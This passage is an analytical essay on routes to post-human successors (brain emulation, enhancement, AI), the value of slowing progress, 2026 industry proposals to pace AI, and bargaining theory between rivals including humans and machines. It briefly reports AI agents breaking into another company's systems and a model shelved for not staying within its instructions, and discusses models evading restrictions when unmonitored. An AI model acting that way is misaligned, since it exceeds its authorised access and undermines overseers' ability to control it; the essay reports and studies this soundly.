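In her talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon notes that the United States was four years ahead of its nearest rival in building the atomic bomb. She says that if a project had a similar lead and emulations that ran a thousand times faster than people, its researchers would have 4,000 years of thinking time to make AI safe.

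The lead would probably be worth much less than that. An experiment that took a computer one day would seem to these researchers to take nearly three years, so they would have far more time to think than to test their ideas. Salamon sees an advantage in this difference in speed, because AI programs that seemed slow to the researchers would be easier to keep track of. But a rival could end the lead at once by stealing one copy of an emulation, and the researchers' aims might change over 4,000 years of thought.

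### Pushing one technology and getting another

Bostrom calls two technologies coupled when developing one tends to bring on the other. Research on emulation could lead to neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any particular person. Bostrom and Eth both consider neuromorphic AI more dangerous than either emulations or AI designed from scratch. It would be messier than AI designed from scratch and so harder to align, and it would lack the compassion that an emulation might inherit. Eth therefore thinks that making a machine more like a brain reduces safety at first and improves it only when the resemblance becomes very close.

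Coupling, where work on one technology leads to another, can cancel the benefit of choosing a safer route. Suppose the total risk is 15 per cent if emulation comes first, 20 per cent if AI built from scratch does, and 30 per cent if brain-like AI does. If a programme aimed at emulation has a one-in-three chance of producing brain-like AI instead, its average risk is two-thirds of 15 plus one-third of 30, or 20 per cent, the same as for AI built from scratch.

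Salamon lists three main inputs to emulation: computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, which models how neurons process information. All three would also speed up brain-like AI. Eth argues that funders could still favour emulation through their choice of projects, because emulation requires more detailed knowledge of the brain than brain-like AI, which depends more on understanding the brain's general principles. He recommends developing nanoscale probes that could record activity inside living brains.

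Newer work makes this separation look harder. Zanichelli and colleagues expect researchers to map the wiring of large brains while they can still record the activity of only a small share of the cells. Researchers would therefore need ways to work out what a neuron does from its structure and molecules. People trying to build brain-like AI could probably use that knowledge too.

However, coupling matters less than it did in 2014, because AI developers have made so much progress without copying the brain and are now more likely to improve their systems by buying chips than by hiring neuroscientists.

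### Do starting values last?

The route could matter because the first successors would help design the next ones. Eth points out that emulations would presumably avoid changes that turned them into people they didn't want to become. He also expects that most people would prefer to upload someone more ethical than themselves rather than someone less ethical. If so, a public debate about whom to scan could lead to first emulations with better values than the average person, and they could pass those values on to the AI they built.

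Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world in which that debate would hardly matter. It covers the period after renting an "em", or emulated worker, has become cheaper than hiring a human. Employers copy the most profitable workers, so Hanson expects most ems to descend from fewer than a thousand people. Employers also choose training and mental adjustments to increase profit. According to Eth's summary, Hanson expects the resulting population to be smarter, more patient, more law-abiding and more devoted to work than people are today.

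The arithmetic of selection supports Hanson's case. Suppose a committee chooses 100 people to scan, and one of them is a worker whose copies multiply 5 per cent faster than everyone else's in each round of copying. That worker's copies would make up half the population after about 94 rounds. If the committee chose ten such workers, their copies would reach half after about 45 rounds. At one round a week, choosing ten instead of one would bring the date forward by less than a year.

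Yet employers would choose which workers to copy by their output, and the copies would keep the rest of each worker's character. Two equally productive accountants might hold opposite views on how to treat animals. Whichever one was scanned first could fill the economy with copies who shared that accountant's view. Copying could therefore remove starting values that reduced output, while making others that had no effect on output much more common.

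Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests that selection might strongly favour a willingness to die for one's group. An employer could save a worker's mind at its most rested and alert, run a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this could increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. Employers could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, keep the best and delete the rest. Most people would try to escape such an arrangement, but Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations who would accept it for the sake of shared aims.

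Some people might accept being deleted and replaced by a copy even without special training. In a survey Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone who believed this might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening, provided a copy from the night before carried on. Others might be willing to die for their country, as some soldiers are, and to do so many times if copies could take up their unfinished projects.

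If copying pushed wages down to the cost of running a computer, even a modest advantage would allow superorganisms to outbid everyone else for hardware. In the economy Shulman considers, which doubles every few weeks, a country that banned them might be overtaken quickly. Superorganisms might also be more dangerous in war, because they could regard the loss of 90 per cent of their members as routine deletion, while individualists would be horrified by a victory with such losses. Once it had enough computers, a superorganism would need only a little over three doublings to recover its numbers.

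Hanson replies in *Shulman On Superorgs* that sharing values is harder than Shulman assumes. Small teams often share values, but nations rarely do. Copies who learned different jobs would grow apart, and there might be no easy way to merge what they had learned into one mind. A single template would probably be worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade could provide most of the same gains, because an em could agree to the terms of its life, including when it would end, before anyone created it. He accepts that groups of copies would coordinate somewhat better than people do, but he sees no reason to expect one group to include all of civilisation.

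Hanson's reply gives good reason to doubt that one superorganism would take over the world. It gives much less reason to think the first emulations' values would last, because people who compete through contracts also face selection. Shulman is more optimistic than Hanson in one respect, because a group that kept restarting its members from saved states could prevent their values from drifting at all. He therefore recommends carefully choosing, testing and educating the earliest emulations to shape their character, in the hope that the groups that later dominated would descend from them.

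Shulman extended the argument to other intelligent software in a seminar the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. Trained AI might keep its starting values less reliably than an emulation restored from a saved state. Catalini and colleagues describe alignment as continual maintenance, because it decays unless people get better at steering AI systems as those systems become more capable. Retraining lets a developer correct a mistake easily, but it also lets a later owner undo the correction.

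Enhanced humans would change most slowly, since selection would take thousands of years to transform a population whose members can't copy themselves. But they could build AI or emulations long before then, and their values would affect the distant future mainly through what they chose to build.

### One leading actor or many

The number of actors in control also affects which outcomes are likely. A single leader would have time for safety tests that a company in a close race might skip, and could restrict copying to prevent selection from changing the population. But nobody outside could correct the leader's mistakes or remove them if they became a tyrant. If many actors shared control, no single actor's errors would determine the whole outcome, though each would feel pressure to take risks before its rivals did.

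If ten independent projects each have a 5 per cent chance of creating something their owners can't control, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. A single project with the same 5 per cent risk, and a further 10 per cent chance that its owners become tyrants, has a total risk of 14.5 per cent. But if the other nine projects could contain four out of five failures, each project's risk of an uncontained failure would fall to 1 per cent, and the total for all ten would fall to about 9.6 per cent.

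Many actors would be safer than one only if they could usually contain a failure by one of them, and whether they could depends on the route to a post-human future. Police can arrest an enhanced human who turns to crime. They would have more trouble with an emulation that had hidden copies of itself in several countries, and more still with an AI that could also improve itself quickly.

Emulation could push towards either one leader or many. A slow transition would give rivals time to catch up, but the first group to succeed could use its fast workers to extend its lead. Shulman thinks emulation would make a singleton easier to create, because a government could staff its army, police and civil service with copies of one loyal person and restart them before their opinions changed. There could be one such official for every resident. The same method could enforce a liberal constitution or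 a permanent tyranny.

He also suggests how rivals could use it without first merging into one state. Two governments that distrust each other would each contribute copies of their officials to joint inspection teams. The inspectors could send only short, public messages, and the governments would regularly restore them to earlier saved states so they would forget any secrets unrelated to a violation.

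### Where the routes stand

Researchers have made progress towards emulation, but mostly with small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one neuron and its connections cost about $16,500 in the first map of a worm's nervous system and roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, thinks new methods could let researchers map a mouse brain in about five years for about $100 million, or less than $2 per neuron.

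A map of the brain alone doesn't reveal how its neurons behave. According to Schons, the most complete recordings of single neurons in an adult animal cover about half of a worm's 300 or so neurons and last a few minutes. In 2024 researchers at Berkeley used a model based on a complete map of a fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, to reproduce the fly's response to sugar, but they had to silence most of the model to do it.

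The same year, a team at Fudan University in China ran a model with as many neurons as a human brain on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120th of a real brain's speed. The model wasn't a copy of any person's brain, because the team had to guess most of the wiring from a coarse MRI scan and gave each neuron far fewer connections than a real one has.

Schons suggests that the first human brain emulation could arrive in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, if work on much smaller brains succeeds. He says it could also take 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute also says human brain emulation is probably a few decades away. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on this goal, so a large increase in funding might bring the date forward.

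Heritable enhancement is even less advanced as a route to post-humans. Only three children are publicly confirmed to have been born from gene-edited embryos, all from the work of He Jiankui, who announced the first two births in 2018 and later went to prison for his experiments. In 2025 several scientific societies called for a ten-year moratorium on such births, while the start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to study embryo editing. Some companies already sell embryo screening that they say predicts intelligence, but the predictions are weak. Even a greatly enhanced child conceived in 2027 would not be old enough to start a research career until about 2050.

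Brain implants are mainly medical devices. Neuralink put its first one in a human in 2024 and had about twenty trial participants by early 2026, who used the implants to control computers. Schons says electrode arrays usually record up to 1,000 neurons at a time, about one in every 86 million in a human brain. These implants are valuable to paralysed people but are far from merging a mind with a machine.

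AI is far ahead of the other routes. Catalini and colleagues note that the first widely used products, such as chatbots and tools that write short pieces of code, did work that people could check in seconds. Companies now sell agents that plan and carry out longer tasks, and their work is much harder to check. Catalini and colleagues expect these agents to transform the world economy within one or two years. That forecast may well be too bold, but even if it were ten years too early, the change would still come before Schons's date for the first human emulation.

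### How much choice remains

*Superintelligence 27* lists the conditions under which Bostrom thinks promoting emulation makes more sense. One is that emulation and AI would otherwise arrive at about the same time, which no longer looks likely. Putting emulation first would now probably require governments to hold back AI for twenty years or more while funding a much larger programme of brain research. Having enhanced humans manage the arrival of AI would require a similar delay.

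People still have considerable choice about what kind of AI comes first. Eth thought it would be extremely hard to specify values such as fairness explicitly, but noted that an AI might instead learn them by observing people and receiving feedback. Systems trained on human writing already start with detailed knowledge of what people value, but they may not care about those things. Developers can decide what a system learns from and how much it may do without permission, and governments can influence how many companies control the most capable systems.

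The slower routes might also matter later. The Conversation mentions the view that people who are uncertain which future is best should go partway down every path. Salamon raises the more specific possibility that a limited and only partly controlled AI could help people develop emulation, and the emulations could then help design more powerful AI. Fast-thinking human minds would then take part in the most dangerous step. This would work only if the limited AI could solve problems that neuroscientists have been unable to solve, and if nobody used an equally capable system to build the more powerful AI first.

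## Influence through the pace of innovation

Delaying AI for twenty years so that brain emulation could catch up would change which successor came first. If every technology were slowed equally, however, the order would stay the same, and civilisation might go through the same events and reach the same end state, only later. Anyone who hopes to shape the end state by changing the pace of innovation therefore has to show that doing so would affect more than the timing.

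### The area under the curve

Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, represents the future as a curve. Its height at time *t*, written *v*(*t*), is the value of everything going on at that moment. For a classical utilitarian, this would be all the happiness in the world minus all the suffering. If humanity's future ends at time τ, its total value is the area under the curve:

*V* = ∫ *v*(*t*) d*t*, from *t* = 0 (now) to *t* = τ.

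Ord gives value the same weight whenever it occurs. His method suits only views that let us add up value from different times, so it can't represent a view that values the average welfare of everyone who will ever live. It also leaves out rights and unbreakable rules.

He compares four simple changes to the curve. An advancement shifts it so that every later stage arrives earlier by the same amount, such as a year. A speed-up compresses it so that civilisation does in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. A gain adds a fixed amount of value at every moment, and an enhancement multiplies the value of every moment by the same factor.

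The value of advancing progress by a year depends on what eventually ends civilisation. If the dying Sun ends it, the end date doesn't change, so civilisation skips a year at today's level and gains a year at the final level. But progress itself might cause the end, for example by producing a weapon that somebody is sure to use. The end would then also come a year sooner, and civilisation would lose a year at today's level without gaining one at the final level.

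Suppose, for example, that value rises steadily from 1 unit a year now to 100 units a year in a thousand years, then stays at 100 until the end, a million years from now.

| Change | Effect if the end date is fixed | Effect if progress brings the end forward |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement of one year | +99 | −1 |
| Permanent speed-up of 1% | about +490 | about −990,000 |
| Gain of 1 unit a year | +1,000,000 | the same, since timing doesn't change |
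| Enhancement of 1% | about +1,000,000 | the same, since timing doesn't change |

The speed-up brings the plateau forward by only about ten years if the end is fixed, but removes nearly ten thousand years from the future if the end moves. The gain of 1 unit and the enhancement of 1 per cent are equal here only because the plateau is at 100 units. If it were at 10,000 units, the enhancement would add 100 units and the gain would still add 1.

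The value of an advancement doesn't depend on how long the future lasts. If civilisation lasted a billion years, arriving a year sooner would still add 99 units, while the 1 per cent enhancement would add a billion.

Ord doubts that true speed-ups, gains and enhancements are common, because somebody else would often have made the same improvement later. Since farming began independently in several places, whoever started it first probably caused only an advancement. Preventing extinction avoids this problem, because extinction is permanent. Raising the chance of survival from 80 to 81 per cent multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, so it does slightly more good than a 1 per cent enhancement. By contrast, Ord thinks that advancing all progress by a year might take as much work as everyone on Earth does in a year.

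In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord applies the same reasoning to the popular case for progress. Historians have shown that progress made people's lives longer and richer, but we can't tell from their evidence whether it will also bring humanity's end forward. If it does, advancing everything is like skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer. Ord says supporters of progress have left a gap in their argument that he hopes someone can fill, but he doesn't argue that progress is bad.

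### Ten trillion lives a second

A year at the final level might be worth vastly more than a year today. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives humanity forgoes by settling space late. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10¹³ stars. Advanced technology might get 10⁴² computing operations per second from each star, and he assumed that a human mind needs about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then support roughly 10³⁸ simulated people at a time. If each lived for a century, every second of delay would mean about 10²⁹ fewer lives. Even with only ten billion biological humans around each star, the loss would exceed ten trillion lives a second.

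Bostrom concluded that anyone who wants the greatest total of worthwhile lives should prioritise making space settlement more likely over making it happen sooner. Galaxies last for billions of years, and ten million years is only 1 per cent of a billion, so raising the chance that humanity eventually settles space by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. People can realistically change the date by only years or decades, so even a slight effect on the probability matters more.

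People who care mainly about those already alive would weigh this differently. About 60 million people now die each year. If advanced medicine could prevent most of those deaths, hundreds of millions more people would die during a ten-year delay. Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to assign less than a 1 per cent chance that some people now alive will survive to share in the benefits. He wrote that anyone who cares mainly about the living has to balance the risk that people die of old age against the risk that a catastrophe kills everyone. People who agree on all the probabilities could therefore still disagree about whether to slow down.

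Bostrom's argument also shows only that safety matters more than speed. Whether going slowly would make anyone safer is a separate matter.

In 2014 Paul Christiano argued that general progress does little for people in the distant future, although he thought it enormously valuable for the next few generations. Growth has to stop eventually, because even at 0.02 per cent a year an economy would become about 10⁸⁷ times as large in a million years, and the Milky Way contains only about 10⁶⁸ atoms. Progress will therefore have largely run its course by the time our distant descendants are alive, whether it happened quickly or slowly. If someone had magically replaced the world of 1800 with the world of 1900, the nineteenth century would have been much more pleasant, but later events would have been the same, only a hundred years earlier.

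Christiano also disputed the idea that a more advanced civilisation copes better with danger, arguing that people create nearly all the problems that could permanently change human affairs, so faster progress brings the problems forward at almost the same rate as the solutions. He cared much less about the pace of progress than about whether people learn to solve problems faster than they learn to cause them.

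Asteroids and supervolcanoes are an exception, since they occur regardless of technological progress. Christiano put the yearly risk from such events and from contact with aliens at less than 0.01 per cent. That is small but not negligible on Ord's scale. In the example above, avoiding a 0.01 per cent chance of losing everything would be worth about 10,000 units, a hundred times the direct benefit of arriving a year sooner. So if pace matters, it matters mostly through its effect on risks and on what becomes permanent.

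### What speed could change besides the date

A slower transition would give people longer to find out what their successors are like. Some necessary steps, such as passing laws, holding elections and watching how a system behaves over several years, take calendar time however fast research moves. Suppose AI systems took over AI research and did ten years of human research in one. If a legislature needed two years to pass a law, the systems it was written for would be replaced before it passed. If a rule held research to three times the human pace, the same progress would take three years and four months.

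This is the main reason proposals to slow AI often focus on an intelligence explosion, also called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones still. But extra time helps only if people use it well, and it would not help with a problem that nobody could solve however much time they had.

The pace of innovation could also affect the number of competitors. If the leading company waits, others catch up, and more projects become able to cause a disaster. The combined risk can then grow quickly, as in the earlier comparison between one project and ten. A slowdown that applied to everyone would avoid this, but it would require an agreement or a common authority.

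It is unclear whether waiting would change who leads in AI. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't train on the output of American models and copy methods that have already worked. If American companies kept each new model private for an extra six months, Chinese ones would have about six months' less progress to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. However, this delay wouldn't slow AI progress inside the companies, where an intelligence explosion would begin.

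Restricting computing power would slow that growth directly. ChinaTalk expects this to shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it, because each step forward requires several times more computing power than the last. If each step required ten times as much, a company that gave up half its computers would fall behind by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of a step.

Finally, slowing one technology lets others arrive before it, and the order of arrival can matter even when the overall pace of progress doesn't. Ord's argument implies that if advancing all progress together would be bad, but advancing some parts would be good, then advancing the remaining parts must be even worse.

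If Hanson is right that values change along with technology and the economy, a community that fears its descendants' values could delay them by slowing innovation, but its descendants would still eventually adopt them.

### Risks of waiting and risks of arriving

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from remaining in a certain condition, so it grows with the time spent there. As long as humanity has no defence against large asteroids, for example, each extra year adds a little to the chance that one hits. A step risk comes from making a transition, and it needn't grow with the time the transition takes, just as running through a minefield twice as fast doesn't halve the danger.

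Faster progress helps with state risks because it shortens the dangerous period. It doesn't by itself reduce a step risk, which arrives sooner. Ord accepts that advancing progress could be good even if it also made humanity's end come sooner, provided it avoided some of the risk in the years it removed.

Suppose the post-human transition would carry a 20 per cent risk of permanent disaster if it happened today. Waiting carries a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, from nuclear war for example. A 50-year delay would then cost 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. Let *s* be the risk of the transition after the delay. Waiting pays if

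0.999⁵⁰ × (1 − *s*) > 0.8,

which means that *s* has to be below about 15.9 per cent. If fifty years of preparation reduced the risk only to 17 per cent, it would have been better not to wait.

| Yearly background risk | Risk over 50 years | Transition risk must fall from 20% to below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% (natural disasters only) | 0.005% | 19.996% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 19.6% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 15.9% |
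| 0.3% | 13.9% | 7.0% |
| 0.5% | 22.2% | impossible |

A 50-year delay would lower the overall chance of success if the background risk were more than about 0.45 per cent a year, even if the delay made the transition perfectly safe. A shorter delay might still help. If every 20 years of preparation halved the transition risk, the best delay at a background risk of 0.5 per cent a year would be about 13 years, and it would raise the overall chance of success from 80 to about 82 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, the best delay would be about 57 years and would raise it to about 92 per cent. Waiting stops being worthwhile once another year adds more background risk than it removes from the transition.

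These figures treat the two risks as independent, which they probably aren't. If governments held back only AI, other dangerous technologies would go on improving, and the background risk might rise during the delay. A standoff over suspected cheating could raise it too. On the other hand, some of today's background risk comes from the race, so slowing down might reduce it. Nobody knows either number well enough to use the calculation to choose a particular delay, but it can help people who disagree about slowing down discuss where they differ, which may be over how dangerous the present is or how much preparation would achieve.

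### What people asked for in 2026

In July 2026 the dispute over pace moved from philosophy papers to the companies building AI. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that employees had published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on 28 July. It later listed 1,386 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI systems' abilities could then outpace anyone's capacity to understand or control them. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for slowing automated AI development.

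Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter's signatories wanted a way to coordinate in future and didn't call for anyone to change speed yet. Their request was narrower than many headlines suggested. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78*, any slowdown would have to be collective, and companies and countries would need a way to check each other's compliance.

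The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the complaints critics quickly raised: established companies wanted rules that would protect them, and the signatories were showing off their virtue, were naive about China, and were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the usual answer to the last complaint, that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. This is a good reply to a demand that one company stop for years, but it is weaker if the demand is only for weeks.

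In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for AI's abilities to grow more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes three steps in his plan. First, outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on standards and limits. Finally, governments would extend that coordination internationally, including to authoritarian states. He wasn't proposing a moratorium, and he expected progress to still seem fast.

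The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, but the two most important governments didn't. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". In China, the essay was accused of following a "Cold War playbook", and the *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that the size of the risk from building AI depends on what developers and societies choose to do, and rejected the idea that it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He drew practical conclusions from this, setting out five principles for American law, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Companies would have to assess risks before each new training run as well as before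 release, and a regulator could ban the release of a model that was too dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes the fourth principle as a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made two proposals of their own that month, including flexible limits on how much more intelligent than humans a superintelligence could become. Such limits would restrict the pace of innovation and, if they lasted, would also be part of the long-run outcome.

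Pachocki proposed measuring progress by perplexity, so that companies could agree not to pass a certain point until they could monitor their models properly. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower scores being better. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), relaying a report by TechCrunch, gives scores of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the newest models. Ordinary perplexity can't fall below 1, the score of a perfect predictor, so these figures must be on some other scale, perhaps a logarithmic one.

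With a shared measure, a limit on the pace of AI development would be much easier to enforce than a promise to be careful. But Pachocki concedes that reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score on that measure, so a company could stay within the limit and still build more capable models. He did not specify a first threshold, and no company had made a binding commitment.

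Some people thought these proposals were too timid. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence. The American lead over China is far shorter than the slowdown this would require. He therefore wanted to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to reach an international agreement. If that failed, he wanted development to resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. ChinaTalk's estimates, if correct, support a slowdown of months without China's cooperation, but not one of many years.

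### What the companies did

OpenAI's pauses followed failures to control its AI systems. In July its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In September it announced a broader pause, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026). Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model* (2026) that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of its instructions in tests.

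By mid-August the whole industry seemed to have slowed. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the lull to a yellow flag in a Formula 1 race, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He called the comparison imperfect because the companies had no formal agreement.

Anthropic's delay was different because no accident prompted it. UA.News reports that the company postponed the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November until January. Amodei said the delay would last longer if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety. Dozens of engineers moved from improving the model's abilities to safety, security and monitoring, and more than a hundred other employees were due to follow. The company also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and moved the training of sensitive models to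 isolated computers. Smaller research projects continued, which Amodei admitted would make up for some of the delay.

The announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public. The pause may have been good publicity, but it also shows that a leading company can wait six weeks without an agreement.

### More than a change of dates?

The clearest case so far looks like a simple postponement. Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, notes that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, within two months of the date planned for GPT-6.1. If the newer model has the same faults as GPT-6.1, the delay changed only the release date, but it might matter more if OpenAI used the time to correct them. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, found the new model more intelligent but less useful in many ways, though a general review like this reveals little about whether the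 model stays within its instructions when unmonitored.

The evidence from Anthropic is better, though still indirect. Engineers who move to safety work and stay there shift the balance of progress toward safety, and that shift could outlast the delay. But counts of engineers and repairs measure effort rather than risk. A more informative test would compare how often two equally capable models, one from before the pause and one from after it, evade their restrictions. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* similarly proposes using safety research to help decide whether the whole field should slow down as recursive self-improvement approaches.

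With the invented figures used earlier (a 20 per cent transition risk and a 0.1 per cent yearly background risk), a six-week delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the transition risk by just one hundredth of a percentage point. However, the calculation assumes that the delay postpones the transition. If another company gets there first, Anthropic's delay will have changed which company leads, but perhaps not when the transition happens.

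The July statement could have an effect without delaying anything. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed it partly because it helps establish common knowledge that coordination may become necessary. A company that privately wants to slow down will probably keep racing if it believes its rivals don't want to, and it has less reason to believe that once the companies' chief scientists have all signed the same statement.

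## Influence through negotiation

Two rivals who each know the other wants to slow down must still agree on terms and keep to them. The same is true of people who want to agree on which successors to build, how to divide the stars, or what humans and machines should do for each other. A bargain could bring about outcomes that no party could reach alone, but it tends to serve the parties who negotiated it.

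### Who can make a deal

Governments are the best-equipped negotiators because they can sign treaties and they control territory, armies and electricity supplies. Companies that develop AI can make promises to one another or to a government, although a new board or owner may abandon those promises. The public bargains mostly indirectly, by withholding votes, work or money, which gives it influence only while somebody needs these things.

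People not yet born can't withhold anything, so somebody has to represent them. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review public bodies' decisions but can't overrule them. Israel's parliament created a similar post in 2001 and left it empty after the first commissioner's term ended in 2006. A representative is in a weak position if the people it is meant to restrain can abolish its office.

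Successors are even harder to represent. Someone who hopes to become an uploaded mind can bargain now on the upload's behalf, but machines that nobody has designed yet can't take part, and the bargain may determine which machines ever exist. If the negotiators choose machines that enjoy serving people, those machines will probably approve of the terms, though machines that wanted independence would resent them. The question of what the successors want therefore has no answer until the negotiators have settled which successors to create. A representative could still press for terms that almost any successor would welcome, such as a ban on creating minds that suffer, and for leaving some decisions until the successors can take part.

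### The cost of fighting

Governments, companies or machines that can't agree may fight instead. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why wars happen. War destroys things that both sides value, so both would do better to agree on its likely result without fighting.

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would cost the two sides *c*ₐ and *c*ᵦ. War is then worth *p* − *c*ₐ to A and 1 − *p* − *c*ᵦ to B, so both prefer any split that gives A a share between

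*p* − *c*ₐ and *p* + *c*ᵦ.

If A would win a war with probability 0.6 and each side would suffer damage worth 0.1 of the prize, A expects 0.5 from fighting and B expects 0.3. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the prize is better for both than war. The width of this range equals the total damage to the two sides, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement.

The result assumes that neither side enjoys taking risks and that the prize is divisible. When a prize can't be divided, such as a throne, Fearon points out that the claimants could take turns, draw lots or pay each other off. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) disputes Fearon's view that indivisible prizes are a separate cause of war, and finds that some bargains are acceptable to both sides even when the prize is indivisible. Even if control of the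 first superintelligence seems indivisible, rivals could draw lots for it or share what it produced. The difficulty would be getting the loser of a draw to accept the result.

### Why rational parties still fail to agree

Negotiation can fail because each side knows things the other doesn't. If A and B each believed they would win with probability 0.8, each would demand at least 0.7 of the prize, and no split could satisfy both. With these costs, agreement is impossible when the two estimates add up to more than 1.2.

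They could compare what they know, but each has a reason to bluff. Suppose both accept that A would win with probability 0.6, but A doesn't know whether the damage to B from fighting would be 0.1 or 0.3. If A demands 0.7, B will give in either way. If A demands 0.9, B will give in only if the damage would be 0.3. Otherwise there is a war, which is worth 0.5 to A. The larger demand is better for A on average if A thinks the higher figure is more likely than not, so A may knowingly accept an almost one in two chance of war. Asking B wouldn't help, because B would claim that the damage would be low even if it wouldn't be.

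Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. The Tsar and his advisers refused to compromise in 1903, largely because they believed Japan was too weak to attack. Japan's leaders had much better intelligence about both armies. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had simply announced that it was strong, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. An AI company that wanted to prove how far ahead it was might face a similar problem, because a convincing demonstration could teach its rivals how to catch up.

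Even complete information isn't enough to prevent war if one side will soon be much stronger. Suppose humans and machines dispute an income of 1 unit a year for ten years. The machines would win a war with probability 0.2 in the first year and 0.9 from the second year on. A war costs each side 1 unit, and the winner takes all the remaining income.

Fighting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 units to the humans and 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 unit to the machines. Both sides would prefer a deal that gave the humans 7.5 units and the machines 2.5. But from the second year, the machines could demand everything, since the humans would then expect a net loss from fighting (0.1 × 9 − 1 = −0.1). Even if the machines let the humans have all of the first year's income, the humans could count on only about 1 unit in total, so they would do better to attack immediately.

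Powell traces such failures to large, rapid shifts in power. In this example, if the machines' chance of winning rose by no more than about two percentage points in the second year, the first year's income would be enough to compensate the humans for waiting. Slowing a transition could therefore make peace easier to keep, even if nobody used the time to make the machines safer.

An advantage to striking first can also prevent a deal from lasting. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it struck first and 0.45 if B did. With the same costs of 0.1, A will keep the peace only if it gets at least 0.65 of the prize, and B only if A gets no more than 0.55, so no division satisfies both. Software that could disable a rival's computers within seconds might create an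 advantage this large. Fearon doubts that states have often faced one, since Europe's great powers had been at peace before 1914 with the same weapons they used in the war. He thinks first-strike advantages more often raise the risk of war by narrowing the range of deals both sides would keep.

### Deposits, inspectors and treaty robots

Assadi counts strong coordination between states as one way to stop competition from deciding the future, and discusses several remedies. One is that countries could place large deposits with a third party and forfeit them if they broke an agreement. Jon Hovi and his collaborators have proposed this for environmental treaties.

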